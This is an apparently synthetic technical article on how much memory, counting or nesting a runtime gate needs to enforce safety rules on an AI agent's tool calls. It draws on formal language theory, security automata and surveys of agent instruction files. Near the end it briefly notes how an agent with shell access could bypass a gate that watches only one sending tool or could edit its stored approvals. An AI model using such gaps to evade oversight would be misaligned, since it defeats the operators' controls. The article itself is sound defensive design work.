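# Which Agent Safety Rules Need Memory, Counting or Nesting to Express

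## What does it mean for a safety rule to need memory, counting or nesting?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are functions that do things like read an inbox, edit a file, run a shell command or send money. Its operators set safety rules on which tool calls it may make. Some of these rules concern one call at a time. For example, a program can enforce "never push to the main branch" by checking only the branch name in each push. Other rules depend on what happened earlier in the run. Whether a $2,000 transfer breaks a daily limit depends on the day's earlier transfers, and whether a deletion is allowed may depend on whether someone approved it first. To enforce rules like these, a program has to store something about the past. Some rules need only a single bit, while others need a growing number, a list of account numbers or a stack of unfinished calls.

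The theory of these differences began in the 1950s with the study of formal languages (sets of sequences of symbols) and the machines that recognise them. Computer scientists later applied it to the behaviour of running programs, and then to security rules.

### Agents, traces and gates

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a rule engine for agents, describes the loop in which an agent usually works. A control program, called the harness, gives the model its task and the history of tool calls and results. The model replies with the next call or ends the task. If it makes a call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the history, and repeats the loop.

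Every recorded step in such a run is an event, whether a tool call, its result or a user's approval. The events of one run, in order, make up its trace. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) represents each call as an action with a type from a finite set Σ (send an email, transfer money) and a fixed number of data values from a domain D, which may be infinite. So transfer(account 4417, $200) and transfer(account 4417, $201) are different actions. A trace is then a word, the technical term for a sequence of such actions. Results and approvals can be represented in the same way.

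A monitor is a program that reads a trace event by event and reports whether the trace breaks a rule. A gate is a monitor that sits between the model and the tools and decides whether to allow each call before it runs. Deciding beforehand matters because people cannot undo a sent email or, often, a payment. In the engine that Tiffany and colleagues built, a call goes through only if the history with the new call appended is still the beginning of some sequence that the policy allows. In Ray's model, a blocked call has no outside effect and does not change the history of effects. A gate that makes no mistakes therefore always starts from a history that complies with the rule, and at each step it only has to decide whether the next call would break the rule.

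### Twelve test rules

The twelve rules below, R1 to R12, are test cases. In R9, a sub-agent is a second agent that the first one starts to do part of its task.

- R1: never push to the main branch.
- R2: delete only after an approval in this session.
- R3: each approval covers one transfer, and approvals do not accumulate.
- R4: at most three transfers in any five minutes.
- R5: at most $5,000 to any one recipient per day.
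- R6: never more refunds than payments, at any point in the run.
- R7: transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned.
- R8: data read from .env (a file that usually holds passwords and keys) never reaches the network, through however many copies.
- R9: a sub-agent may use only permissions that its caller held, and the caller gets its own set back when the sub-agent finishes.
- R10: every payment eventually receives a confirmation.
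- R11: never email personal data to an unapproved recipient.
- R12: at most 100 emails a day across all sessions.

Several of these rules resemble examples in the research literature. Ray's running example is an assistant that handles email and payments, and two of its three policies are in effect R11 and a version of R5 with an unspecified cap. R7 resembles a case from Tiffany and colleagues, in which a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A plain list of permitted tools would have to include both the tool that lists transactions and the tool that sends money, which would permit a payment of any size to anyone. The rule should require the agent to list the transactions first, and then send money only to a sender and in an amount that appear among them. Nobody can write the account number into the rule beforehand, because the agent learns it partway through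 the run.

R11 needs no history, because the email and a list of approved recipients are enough to decide it. The difficulty is instead in judging whether a text contains personal data, and extra memory doesn't remove it. In practice, a classifier or another language model makes that judgment, and it makes mistakes. Ray calls such a condition a semantic predicate and keeps it separate from conditions that a program can check exactly.

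### Safety properties and bad prefixes

A gate can act only on what has happened so far, so it suits rules whose violations show up at a definite moment. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines such rules as safety properties. If a run breaks a safety property, a "bad thing" happens at some identifiable point, and nothing later can remedy it.

Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, state the definition in terms of prefixes. Let L be the set of infinite sequences that a rule allows. A finite sequence x is a bad prefix for L if x·y lies outside L for every infinite continuation y. It is a minimal bad prefix if no shorter beginning of x is already bad. L is a safety language if every infinite sequence outside L has a bad prefix. In one of their examples L contains only the sequences 000… and 111…. Any other sequence of zeros and ones contains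 01 or 10 somewhere, and from that point no continuation can bring it back into L. (Agents' runs end, unlike these sequences, but one can treat a finished run as if idle steps followed it for ever.)

Under R2, the trace "read, delete" is a minimal bad prefix. A late approval does not repair it, so "read, delete, approve" is also a bad prefix. R10 has no bad prefixes, because a payment that has waited a thousand steps may still be confirmed at the next one. R10 is therefore not a safety property, and a gate cannot enforce it. A rule that depends on history can still be a safety property. Basin and colleagues (2012) count history-based access control, where a program's earlier actions affect what it may do now, among the safety properties.

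A safety rule can be defined by the set of finite traces it forbids. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) starts from such a set and requires that every extension of a forbidden trace is also forbidden. It proves that a monitor can stop every forbidden trace and no permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which traces are in the set. This result limits what any monitor can do, but it doesn't show how much machinery a particular rule needs. One of Ray's theorems is more useful for that question, and it covers gates with a fixed set of control states plus some registers and counters. Such a gate can exactly enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and a machine of the same design recognises its good prefixes, which are the traces that contain no violation. The theorem excludes rules that no run can satisfy, and it assumes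 that the answers to any semantic predicates are given. We can therefore find out what a gate needs by asking what kind of machine recognises the rule's good prefixes, and formal language theory has many results that help answer this.

### The ladder of regular, context-free and richer languages

In formal language theory, a language is any set of finite sequences of symbols from some alphabet. For a safety rule, the symbols are events and the language is the set of traces that the rule allows. In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky described what became the standard ordering of languages into four classes, the Chomsky hierarchy. Each class has a matching type of machine, and each class after the first properly contains the one before it.

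| Class | What the machine has for storage | Tiny example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states | One or more reads, then one send |
| Context-free | States and a stack | n opens, then n closes |
| Context-sensitive | A work tape no longer than a constant times the input | n requests, then n approvals, then n transfers |
| Recursively enumerable | An unlimited tape (a Turing machine) | Texts of programs that eventually halt |

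In the regular example, as long as a run has not broken the rule, a machine only needs to remember whether a read has occurred and whether the send has occurred. It does not need to count the reads. In the second example, the number of unclosed opens matters, so the machine must add an item to its stack at each open and remove one at each close, and the stack may grow without limit. If there is only one kind of open, the items are all alike and a single counter can replace the stack. But if an agent can start either a research sub-agent or a coding sub-agent, and the one that started last must finish first, the machine needs the stack to track the order of the items as well as their number.

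A safety property is regular exactly when its bad prefixes form a regular language (Kfoury 2018, *regular safety properties*). Describing the allowed traces instead of the forbidden ones doesn't change whether the property is regular, because the complement of a regular language is also regular.

The classes in the ladder differ in the kind of storage a monitor needs, not in how hard the monitor is to program. For example, a monitor can decide the context-sensitive example with two counters and a handful of states. It raises both counters at each request, lowers the first at each approval and the second at each transfer, and checks at the end that both are zero. Every rule above a stateless one needs "memory" in the loose sense, so it is more useful to distinguish between a fixed number of states, a counter with no upper limit, and a stack.

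### Data values as a second dimension

All of this assumes a finite alphabet, but events in an agent's trace carry account numbers, file paths and amounts, which have a practically endless range of values. *Scoped MSO, Register Automata, and Expressions* (Piórkowski, 2026) shows that over an infinite alphabet, finite automata fail even on the language of all sequences that consist of one symbol. A finite automaton needs one transition for each symbol, so it would need infinitely many.

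The standard solution is to split each event into a label from a finite set and a data value from an infinite one, and to let the machine store a few values and compare them with later ones. A register automaton is a finite automaton with a fixed number of registers for storing these values. If a rule requires every later transfer to go to the same account as the first, one register is enough, whichever account that is.

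R7 needs more than a fixed number of registers. *Set Augmented Finite Automata over Infinite Alphabets* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and Guha, 2023) gives as an example the language in which every value that occurs with label a has already occurred with label b. This is R7 if a means "transfer to" and b means "lookup returned". A monitor with k registers can hold only k accounts. After lookups have returned k+1 different accounts, it has dropped at least one and cannot distinguish that account from one that no lookup returned. Set augmented finite automata replace the registers with sets, and can insert the current value into a set or test whether it is already there. R7 then needs only one set and very little finite-state control.

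The need for data is separate from the need for counting or nesting. R6 requires a number that can grow without limit, regardless of whose payments they were. R7 requires an unlimited number of values but no arithmetic. R5 combines the two requirements. Ray's monitor for R5 keeps a counter for each pair of recipient and day, and allows a transfer of v dollars only if the amount already spent plus v stays within the cap.

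Sequences with data also lack a hierarchy as tidy as the one for finite alphabets. Over a finite alphabet, finite automata, regular expressions and monadic second-order logic all define exactly the regular languages, which is good evidence that the class is a natural one. Piórkowski notes that the automata and logics for sequences with data are often incomparable, meaning each can define languages the other cannot, and that no single class serves as "the" regular languages. Calling a rule over account numbers "finite-state" is therefore ambiguous unless the type of automaton is specified.

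### A working test

How does one show that a rule really needs more than a fixed number of states, and that no clever encoding would do? The tool for this is a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. Take two histories x and y and look for a continuation z such that the rule allows one of xz and yz and forbids the other. If there is such a z, a monitor must be in different states after x and after y, because from the same state it would return the same verdict on both. If there is none, one state can serve for both histories. In symbols, with L now the set of finite traces that the rule allows,

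x ≡ y if and only if, for every z, xz ∈ L exactly when yz ∈ L.

The relation ≡ divides all histories into groups. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, L is regular if and only if there are finitely many groups, in which case the smallest deterministic automaton for L has one state for each group.

R1, like every stateless rule, has only one group of compliant histories. Whatever the agent has done before, a push to main breaks the rule and any other action is allowed.

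R2 needs two live states, "no approval yet" and "approval given". One state is not enough because "delete" breaks the rule after an empty history but is fine after "approve". Two are enough because all histories with no approval and no deletion behave alike from then on, as do all compliant histories with an approval. The theorem also counts a third group, the traces that have already broken the rule, but a gate never enters it because the gate blocks the offending call. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) draws an automaton of the same size for the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Unlike in R2, the restricted action is allowed at first, and a single file read forbids it permanently.

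R6, which forbids refunds from outnumbering payments, requires counting. Suppose a history of n payments and a history of n+1 payments are each followed by n+1 refunds. The first run ends with one refund too many, while the second is valid. The same continuation separates n+1 payments from any smaller number, so each number of payments forms its own group and there are infinitely many groups. A monitor with a fixed number of states, say 1,000, therefore cannot enforce the rule. There are 1,001 histories consisting of 0 to 1,000 payments, so at least two of them end in the same state. Suppose these are the histories with 300 and 700 payments. After 700 refunds, the monitor must treat both runs alike, so it either allows 700 refunds against 300 payments or blocks a valid run. A single counter solves the problem. The gate adds one at each payment, subtracts one at each refund, and blocks a refund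 when the counter is at zero.

The test needs care when a rule depends on data values. Under R7, a history in which the lookup returned account A differs from one in which it returned account B, because a transfer to A is allowed only after the first. There is no limit on the number of accounts, so there are infinitely many groups, as there would be even for a rule that needs only one register. The plain theorem correctly classifies these rules as not regular, but it doesn't distinguish rules that need counters from rules that need registers. *A Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Register Automata and Symbolic Trace Languages* (2020) extends the idea to symbolic traces, in which variables and conditions on them replace concrete values. "The lookup returned some account v" is then a single history, whichever account it was.

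### How modelling choices move a rule

Applying the test to a rule requires deciding what a trace contains. Schneider deliberately leaves that decision open, treating sequences of small actions, larger steps, program states or state–action pairs as equally acceptable. The theory works with any of these, but the choice can change how a particular rule is classified.

The choice of which events to record matters most. If users give their approvals in a chat window that the harness does not log, no monitor can decide R2, however much memory it has. If the harness instead stamps every delete call with a field that shows whether an approval exists, R2 becomes stateless, because the harness now keeps the one bit of memory that the monitor would have needed. R4 needs timestamps that the agent cannot forge. R12 needs a trace that runs across sessions, because a gate that resets with each session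 will let through 100 emails in every one. R8 needs a trace that records each copy. If the agent runs a script that reads .env and writes its contents to another file, and the trace contains only "run script", the monitor cannot track the copy.

Numbers can be removed from a rule in the same way. *CEDAR* (2026), which uses finite automata to guide agents in a simulated environment, replaces an inventory count with symbols such as has_3_cobblestone, so something outside the automaton still has to count the cobblestones. The successful traces are regular if, as the paper requires, a finite list of such milestones covers all of a task's numerical requirements and each subtask succeeds or fails within a fixed number of events.

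A fixed bound has a similar effect. If no session can contain more than 50 payments, the balance in R6 runs from 0 to 50, so 51 states are enough. A rule with a cap, such as R5, already contains its bound, because the counter can stop at the cap. The same applies to values. If a company pays only 20 suppliers, a monitor for R7 has to record which of them a lookup has returned so far, which takes 2²⁰ states, a little over a million. Strictly speaking, every real monitor is a finite-state machine, because computers have finite memory. The classes are still informative because they describe how storage grows as runs get longer. In practice, a monitor for R7 would store a set of up to 20 suppliers instead of listing a million states, and the set would still work if the company added another supplier.

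Adding identifiers to events can move a rule from the ladder to the data dimension. Suppose each refund must name the payment it reverses, and no two refunds may name the same payment. A gate can then keep a set of payments still open to refund and look up each refund's payment in it, without counting. This rule is somewhat stricter than R6, because two partial refunds against one payment break it even when another payment has not been refunded. Likewise, in R9, a record of which call started which can replace the stack, provided that every event carries the number of the call it belongs to.

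## How many of the rules people write for agents depend on what happened before?

About one in six of the rules that software projects write for their coding agents depends on more than one event. This figure comes from a count of rules in instruction files, reported in *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a policy engine that runs inside the operating system. Instruction files are text files, with names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which developers explain how coding agents should work on a project. The harness passes the text to the model, which may or may not follow it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 14 of 21 production agent systems let users write policies, and that these systems tend to rely on natural-language files of this kind.

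### A count of instruction files

The sample consists of 64 popular public GitHub repositories as they stood on 23 May 2026, with a median of 20,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Zheng and colleagues favoured AI-agent projects created after 2025 and left out inactive projects, stubs, and projects with fake stars. The repositories contained 84 instruction files, which yielded 2,116 statements, each making one claim or setting one constraint.

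Language models did most of the labelling. They extracted the statements in two passes and recorded whether each one was a rule or a description, its topic, what kind of check could enforce it, and what outside information that check would need. A script confirmed that the statements covered the files completely and matched them word for word, and separate Claude and Codex agents cross-checked the results. Human annotators then reviewed a sample of 100 statements, spread across the categories, and found the labels correct. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a sample of 100 can miss errors that rare, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

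Of the 2,116 statements, 1,361 (64%) were policies, meaning they require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest were descriptions, such as "The backend uses Express with TypeScript." The share of policies ranged from zero in one repository to 97% in another. Zheng and colleagues assigned each policy to the first of four tiers that fit it.

| Tier | What the rule is about | Share of policies | Example |
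|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic-only | Reasoning, communication or style of output | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| Content | What a file contains | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| Per-event | A single command, file access or network connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Cross-event | The order of events, or the flow of data between them | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

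Cross-event rules make up 16% of all the rules, but about 36% of the rules about actions (the per-event and cross-event tiers), which are the ones a gate would usually enforce. The 16% figure also counts content rules, which concern the text of the code. Projects can leave those to linters, which are programs that check code for errors and style.

A gate that checks only the current call can therefore handle most rules, but it will miss at least one in most projects, because 81% of the repositories contain a cross-event rule. This minority of rules can appear in most repositories because a repository has about 21 policies on average. If cross-event rules were scattered at random, a repository with 21 policies would have a 97% chance of containing one. The actual share is lower, presumably because some repositories have few policies and others have many cross-event rules. Such rules are especially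 common in directions about the development process, which account for 39.5% of them.

Zheng and colleagues describe four recurring patterns:

- Temporal ordering, where one action must come before another: "run tests before committing".
- Cross-file consistency, where a change in one place requires a change in another: "update docs when behavior changes".
- Multi-step workflows, such as release checklists in which the agent must pass a check before it continues.
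- Conditional triggers, where one operation calls for another: "if you change specs, also update the SDK" (the library that outside developers use).

Cross-event rules are also the least complete as written. Of these rules, 95% leave out information that a program would need to enforce them, compared with 58% of content rules. For 77% of cross-event rules, the missing information is about the project. For example, "run the full test suite" does not name the command to use. For another 19%, it is about the current task, such as what the user has asked for or approved. Even when the automaton for a rule is obvious, someone may still have to define its alphabet by deciding which commands count as running the tests and which count as committing. A fixed list of ready-made rules would therefore cover very few of the cross-event rules in these files.

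### How much memory the published examples need

The cross-event tier covers rules that need anything from a single stored bit to a stack, and Zheng and colleagues do not divide it by type of memory. The last column of the table below shows the results of applying the Myhill–Nerode test by hand to their published examples, and is not part of their study. The table includes every distinct example that depends on earlier events, even those they placed in another tier.

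| Rule | Tier | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Run the full test suite before committing." | Cross-event | Two states |
| Re-run the code generator after changing the schema | Cross-event | Two states |
| "Update docs when behavior changes" | Cross-event | Two states, plus a judge of what counts as a change in behaviour |
| "If you change specs, also update the SDK" | Cross-event | Two states |
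| Release checklist with k steps in a fixed order | Cross-event | k + 1 states |
| "Data read from .env must not reach the network." | Cross-event | A label on each file and process that the data may have influenced |
| "Sub-agents may only write to their assigned directory" | Cross-event | A record of each sub-agent's directory |
| "Do not update dependencies without approval." | Per-event | Two states |
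| "Always explain your reasoning before changes." | Semantic-only | Two states, plus a judge of what counts as an explanation |

In the engine's version of the testing rule, the agent may commit only if the tests have passed since the last edit to the source code. Each edit returns the monitor to its first state, whereas an approval under R2 remains valid for the whole session. Two states are still enough. The rules on documentation and the SDK need a deadline before a gate can enforce them. Without one, they resemble R10. If the commit is the deadline, the monitor stores one bit recording whether an update is still owed, and blocks the commit while that bit is set.

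Seven of the nine examples need only a fixed number of states. The other two, on .env and on sub-agents' directories, require the monitor to store data about a number of files or agents that isn't fixed in advance. No example requires an unlimited counter or a stack. Researchers picked these nine examples to illustrate a paper, so they can't support percentages. The engine's rule language is also evidence, because it has no counters or stack, yet a language model translated all 607 per-event and cross-event policies into it. The language does have labels that spread between files and processes, and conditions of the form "after X since Y". About 170 of the translations use an after/since condition, and 95 attach a label to data from particular files. A translation can compile and still omit part of a rule, and human annotators reviewed only 100 of them. Some rate limits or running totals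 may therefore have been lost, but such rules are unlikely to be common in these files.

The 16% figure is probably too low. Each policy goes into the first tier that fits, and the cross-event tier is last, so a rule that combines history with some other feature tends to end up elsewhere. The rule about updating dependencies counts as per-event, but a gate has to record whether an approval has already arrived, as in R2. (If each approval names a package, the gate needs a set of names.) The rule about explaining changes is in the semantic-only tier because recognising an explanation requires judging its meaning, but the rule also requires the explanation to come before the change.

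A more serious limitation is that all 64 repositories are software projects. Agents that issue refunds or change bookings work under rules about amounts, limits and customers' accounts, so counting and stored data may matter more for them. Many of the rules in the sample also have little to do with safety. For example, running the tests before a commit mainly protects code quality.

### Older collections of specifications

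Engineers wrote rules about sequences of events long before there were AI agents. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 such specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and their own students. The systems ranged from hardware protocols to avionics and databases. Of the 555, 511 (92%) fitted one of eight patterns. The table regroups their counts by what a monitor would have to remember.

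| Type of specification | Number | Share | Similar test rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something always or never happens, throughout the run | 151 | 27% | R1 |
| Something always or never happens, during part of the run | 53 | 10% | None |
| P happens only after Q | 26 | 5% | R2 |
| Whenever P happens, Q follows | 245 | 44% | R10 |
| Something must happen at some point | 26 | 5% | None |
| Longer chains of events, or a fixed number of occurrences | 10 | 2% | R4, without the clock |
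| No matching pattern | 44 | 8% | None |

Only the first row is close to stateless, and up to 13 of its 151 specifications contain a hidden requirement about the future. The share of stateless rules is much lower than in the instruction files. One reason is that people wrote these specifications to check designs in advance, and a tool that analyses a whole design can verify that every request eventually gets a reply. A gate can't enforce this (see R10). If we leave out the unmatched rules and those that require something to happen later, about 65% of the rest apply throughout the run and need no history. The figure for the rules about actions in *ActPlane* is 64%, but the two collections differ so much that the similarity may be a coincidence.

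No specification in the survey requires an unlimited counter or a stack, but this reflects how the researchers collected them. According to the Property Specification Patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications*, they asked in spring 1998 for requirements that existing finite-state tools might verify, so people had no reason to submit requirements beyond those tools.

The notation also affected what people wrote. Just one of the 555 specifications limits how many times something may happen. A typical rule of this kind is that an elevator may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. In the temporal logic that many tools used, this rule becomes a formula with several layers of nested operators. Dwyer and colleagues compared specifications that they and their associates had written before and after developing their catalogue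 of patterns. The share that applied to only part of a run rose from 5% of the 165 earlier specifications to 33% of the 139 later ones. The two sets covered different systems, so the catalogue may not explain the whole increase. Still, complex rules may be rare in a formal language more because they are hard to write than because people don't need them.

Rule collections for JavaMOP, a tool that monitors Java programs as they run, avoid part of this problem because the tool accepts richer notations. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) lists regular expressions, finite-state machines, temporal logic, context-free grammars and a temporal logic with calls and returns among them. In *Towards Categorizing and Formalizing the JDK API*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2012) wrote 137 specifications from about 220,000 words of documentation for three core Java packages. They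 used whichever notation seemed most intuitive for each rule, and every pattern was a regular expression, a finite-state machine or a temporal formula. Some rules were stateless and needed no pattern, because a single event was enough to violate them. The breakdowns by package and severity do not show how many rules were stateless.

Some rules with simple patterns still needed more than a fixed amount of memory. One of them concerns pipes, which pass data from one stream to another. A single thread should not both write to a pipe and read from it, because it may end up waiting for itself. The pattern is short, requiring only that the thread either only writes or only reads after the pipe is created. But JavaMOP needs a separate monitor for each combination of input stream, output stream and thread, and a program can create any number of these. Lee and colleagues found that many of the Java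 rules relate two or more objects in this way. Memory grows because of the data values, as in R7, while the control of each monitor stays small.

The collection also leaves out some rules that its tools could not check. For example, the documentation warns programmers never to use one method's estimate of the remaining bytes to set the size of a buffer meant to hold all the data. To check this, a monitor would have to follow the returned number through the program's variables, which most monitoring tools can't do. The collection therefore probably underrepresents rules about the flow of data.

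A later version of the collection, which covers a fourth package, includes context-free grammars. *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs* (Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, 2019) uses 182 of its specifications and lists grammars among the notations, but doesn't give a number for each notation there. If the original 137 kept their notations, at most 45 of the 182 (25%) use a grammar. Even fewer may need one, because every regular language also has a context-free grammar. These counts also give equal weight to useful and useless rules. When the researchers monitored the tests of 200 open-source projects, only 11 of the 182 specifications led them to a bug.

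### Clauses in privacy law

Laws are a useful check on these collections because legislators do not write them with a monitoring tool in mind. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) translates into logic the clauses of two US laws on disclosing health information (HIPAA) and financial information (GLBA). Of the 84 HIPAA clauses it includes, 58 permit a disclosure under some condition, 7 forbid one unless a condition holds, and 19 are exceptions. A disclosure is lawful if it satisfies at least one permission and all restrictions.

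DeYoung and colleagues sorted the clauses by how much human auditing they require and did not count how many depend on history, but the structure of the law gives a rough idea. Many of the permissions list purposes, such as treatment or public health, so a monitor given the purpose can often decide from the disclosure alone. Most of the seven restrictions come from sections on consent, opting out and patients' requests for their records, where the decision also depends on other events.

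Some of the 15 clauses from GLBA require more. A bank may share a customer's data with an outside company only if it gave the customer a chance to opt out, enough time has passed, and the customer has not opted out since. A monitor for this rule needs a small amount of state and a timestamp for each customer and company. Under another clause, a company that received data from a bank may pass it on only if the bank could lawfully have sent it to the new recipient directly. The definition of a lawful disclosure therefore refers to itself, and the researchers added a special operator to their logic to express this.

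They also found a loophole in that clause. The restriction does not apply to a company that obtains the data second-hand, because that company did not receive it from a bank. To close the loophole, a monitor would have to trace the data back to the bank through any number of companies, as with the copies in R8.

Virtually all of HIPAA's clauses, however, are like R11 in that they depend on someone's purpose or belief, and for most of them this is a bigger obstacle than the need for memory. DeYoung and colleagues estimated that 17 of the 84 clauses (20%) could be enforced without any human review of individual disclosures, and 47 (56%) with little or none. The other 37 include a clause that lets a hospital report a death to the police if it suspects a crime. A medical or legal expert would have to review whether the suspicion was genuine.

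## Which rules need only a fixed amount of memory?

Many of the history-dependent rules in these collections need only a few states. The table lists some common kinds and the number of states a monitor needs for each while the rule is unbroken.

| Rule | States | What the monitor records |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only after an approval (R2) | 2 | Whether an approval has arrived |
| Each approval covers one transfer (R3) | 2 | Whether there is an unused approval |
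| Send nothing after the user revokes permission | 2 | Whether the user has revoked it |
| Test, then build, then deploy | 4 | How many of the steps are complete |
| Only one of two sub-agents may edit the database at a time | 3 | Whether the database is free, with A or with B |
| Send nothing outside after reading confidential data | 2 | Whether such a read has occurred |

These numbers stay the same however long the run lasts. The number for the shared database depends on knowing the sub-agents in advance. With n sub-agents, the monitor needs n + 1 states. If the agent can start any number of sub-agents, the monitor needs a register to store the current editor's identifier. One register is enough because there is only one editor at a time.

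The rule on confidential data is a coarse substitute for R8. Within one session, it keeps the contents of .env off the network without tracking copies, because it blocks every outside message after the agent reads the file. But an agent that reads .env to start a test server can then no longer push its finished code. According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent information leaks generally enforce a stricter rule like this one, which rules out some harmless runs along with the leaks.

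### An automaton for one-use approval

The monitor for R3 starts in the state "no approval" and follows this table:

| Current state | approve | transfer | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Go to "approval ready" | Deny | Stay |
| Approval ready | Stay | Allow, and go to "no approval" | Stay |

Suppose the user approves twice, and the agent then looks up an account and attempts two transfers.

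| Event | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | No approval | Allow | Approval ready |
| approve | Approval ready | Allow | Approval ready |
| lookup | Approval ready | Allow | Approval ready |
| transfer | Approval ready | Allow | No approval |
| transfer | No approval | Deny | |

The extra approval has no effect because the monitor is already in "approval ready". If approvals accumulated, the monitor would have to count them, and no fixed number of states would be enough. The rule would then have the same structure as R6, with approvals in place of payments and transfers in place of refunds. A compromise is to cap unused approvals at three, which takes four states.

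An approval may also name a recipient and an amount. The monitor then needs only one register for each, because a new approval replaces the old one.

### Security automata and execution monitoring

Schneider calls a machine of this kind a security automaton. It has a set Q of states, some of them initial, a set I of input symbols, and a transition function δ: Q × I → 2^Q, which gives the possible next states for each state and symbol. Because δ may give several next states, the machine tracks a set Q′ of current states. When it reads a symbol s, it replaces Q′ with the union of δ(q, s) over all q in Q′. If the new Q′ is empty, the machine has no possible move and rejects the run. Unlike an ordinary finite automaton, which accepts an input only if it ends in a final state, a security automaton has no final states and accepts any run on which it can keep moving. In the automaton for R3, the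 state "no approval" has no move on a transfer.

Larger automata are easier to write with variables than with a diagram. Schneider uses guarded commands, each of which consists of a condition and an update that happens when the condition is true. R3 needs a single true-or-false variable, *ready*, and three commands:

- If the event is an approval, set *ready* to true.
- If the event is a transfer and *ready* is true, set *ready* to false.
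- If the event is anything else, change nothing.

No command covers a transfer when *ready* is false, so the automaton rejects it.

A security automaton may have infinitely many states, so it need not be a finite-state machine. One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values, which requires a running total with no upper limit. He expected such rules to matter little in practice, because the security policies of the time needed only modest storage and he saw no reason why more specialised policies would need more. The instruction files for coding agents mostly fit this expectation, but rules about payments, such as R6 and R7, may not.

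Schneider calls this kind of enforcement execution monitoring. The monitor watches a program's steps and stops the program if the next step would break the rule. It has no information about what the program will do later or could have done instead. The definition excludes compilers and other tools that examine the whole program in advance, as well as tools that modify the program before it runs. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) says that whenever the program attempts an action, the monitor must either accept it immediately or abort the run. Instead of aborting the run, a gate for an agent usually returns an error message and lets the agent try something else. Schneider argues that this option would not change which policies monitors can enforce, but monitors that can also insert or hold back actions, known as edit automata, can enforce more.

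Execution monitoring only works if the monitor's storage fits in a real computer's memory and the monitor can prevent the event that would break the rule. For example, "nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. If the limit is 60 program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before the 61st step.

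The program must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. If a coding agent has shell access, for instance, the gate should not keep its record of approvals in a file the agent can edit. And the monitor must receive every relevant event. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages has to cover every way of sending one, including obscure ones. An agent with a shell can send data by email, in a web request or in a push to a public repository. If the monitor recognises only the email tool, the agent can get around the rule even though the automaton is correct.

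### Remembering which events occurred but not their order

Some rules need even less information than a general finite automaton can store. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that record only which events have occurred, not their order or number. The state of such a monitor, called a shallow-history automaton, is a set H of events. When the monitor allows an event a, H becomes H ∪ {a}. Whoever writes a rule can choose which events to allow for each H, but can't change how H is updated. With n possible events, the monitor needs n bits.

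This is enough for R2, where the monitor allows a deletion if H contains an approval. It is also enough for the rule on confidential data, where the monitor allows a message if H does not contain a confidential read.

A more elaborate example is the Chinese Wall policy, which prevents conflicts of interest in businesses such as consulting. The policy groups files by company, and groups companies that compete with one another into conflict classes. A consultant may open a file in either of two cases:

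- The consultant has already opened a file from the same company.
- The consultant has not opened any file from that company's conflict class.

Suppose an agent at a consulting firm opens a file about Bank A. It may then open other files about Bank A, or files about an oil company, but nothing about Bank B. The order in which it opened earlier files makes no difference, so the set of those files is all the monitor needs. (If new files and companies can appear at any time, this set has no fixed limit, and the rule is no longer finite-state.)

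Fong also shows that these automata can enforce one-out-of-k authorisation, which sorts programs into types by what they do. For example, a browser may connect to the network and an editor may open the user's files, but no type of program may do both. A program that opens a network connection therefore loses access to the user's files. The monitor allows an event a if at least one type has permission for everything in H ∪ {a}. The same method would work for an agent that may browse the web or read private documents in a session, but not both.

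R3 is beyond a shallow-history automaton. Compare these two histories:

- approve, transfer
- approve, transfer, approve

Both produce the set {approve, transfer}, so the monitor must treat the next transfer the same way after either history. But R3 forbids a transfer after the first history and allows one after the second. Similarly, the rule that the tests must have passed since the last edit distinguishes "edit, test" from "test, edit", which also produce the same set. Fong's proof uses a policy that allows only the sequences abcd and badc and their prefixes. The set is {a, b} after both ab and ba, so any shallow-history automaton that accepts both sequences must also accept abdc and bacd.

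The monitor cannot enforce R3 because its set can only grow. Fong therefore considers a variant that can also delete events, so it can enforce R3 by deleting "approve" at each transfer. This variant still cannot enforce every finite-state rule. If the only event is "send email", the set is either empty or {send email}, so the monitor has only two states, but a limit of five emails per session needs six.

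Numbering the events would remove these limitations. If each event carries its position in the run, the whole sequence can be recovered from the set, and Fong notes that a shallow-history automaton can then enforce anything a security automaton can. However, numbered events never repeat, so the set grows with every step.

### One-use approval in temporal logic

Policy authors often write formulas instead of drawing automata. Past-time temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators that look back along the trace:

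- *once* p: p is true now or was true at some earlier event.
- *previously* p: there was an event just before this one, and p was true then.
- p *since* q: q is true now or was true at some earlier event, and p has been true at every event after that, up to and including the current one.

R2 then becomes

always (delete → once approve).

R3 needs "since", because a transfer uses up the approval:

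always (transfer → previously (¬transfer since approve)).

Every transfer must come after an approval, with no other transfer in between. "Previously" is necessary because the current event is itself a transfer, so "¬transfer since approve" is always false at that event.

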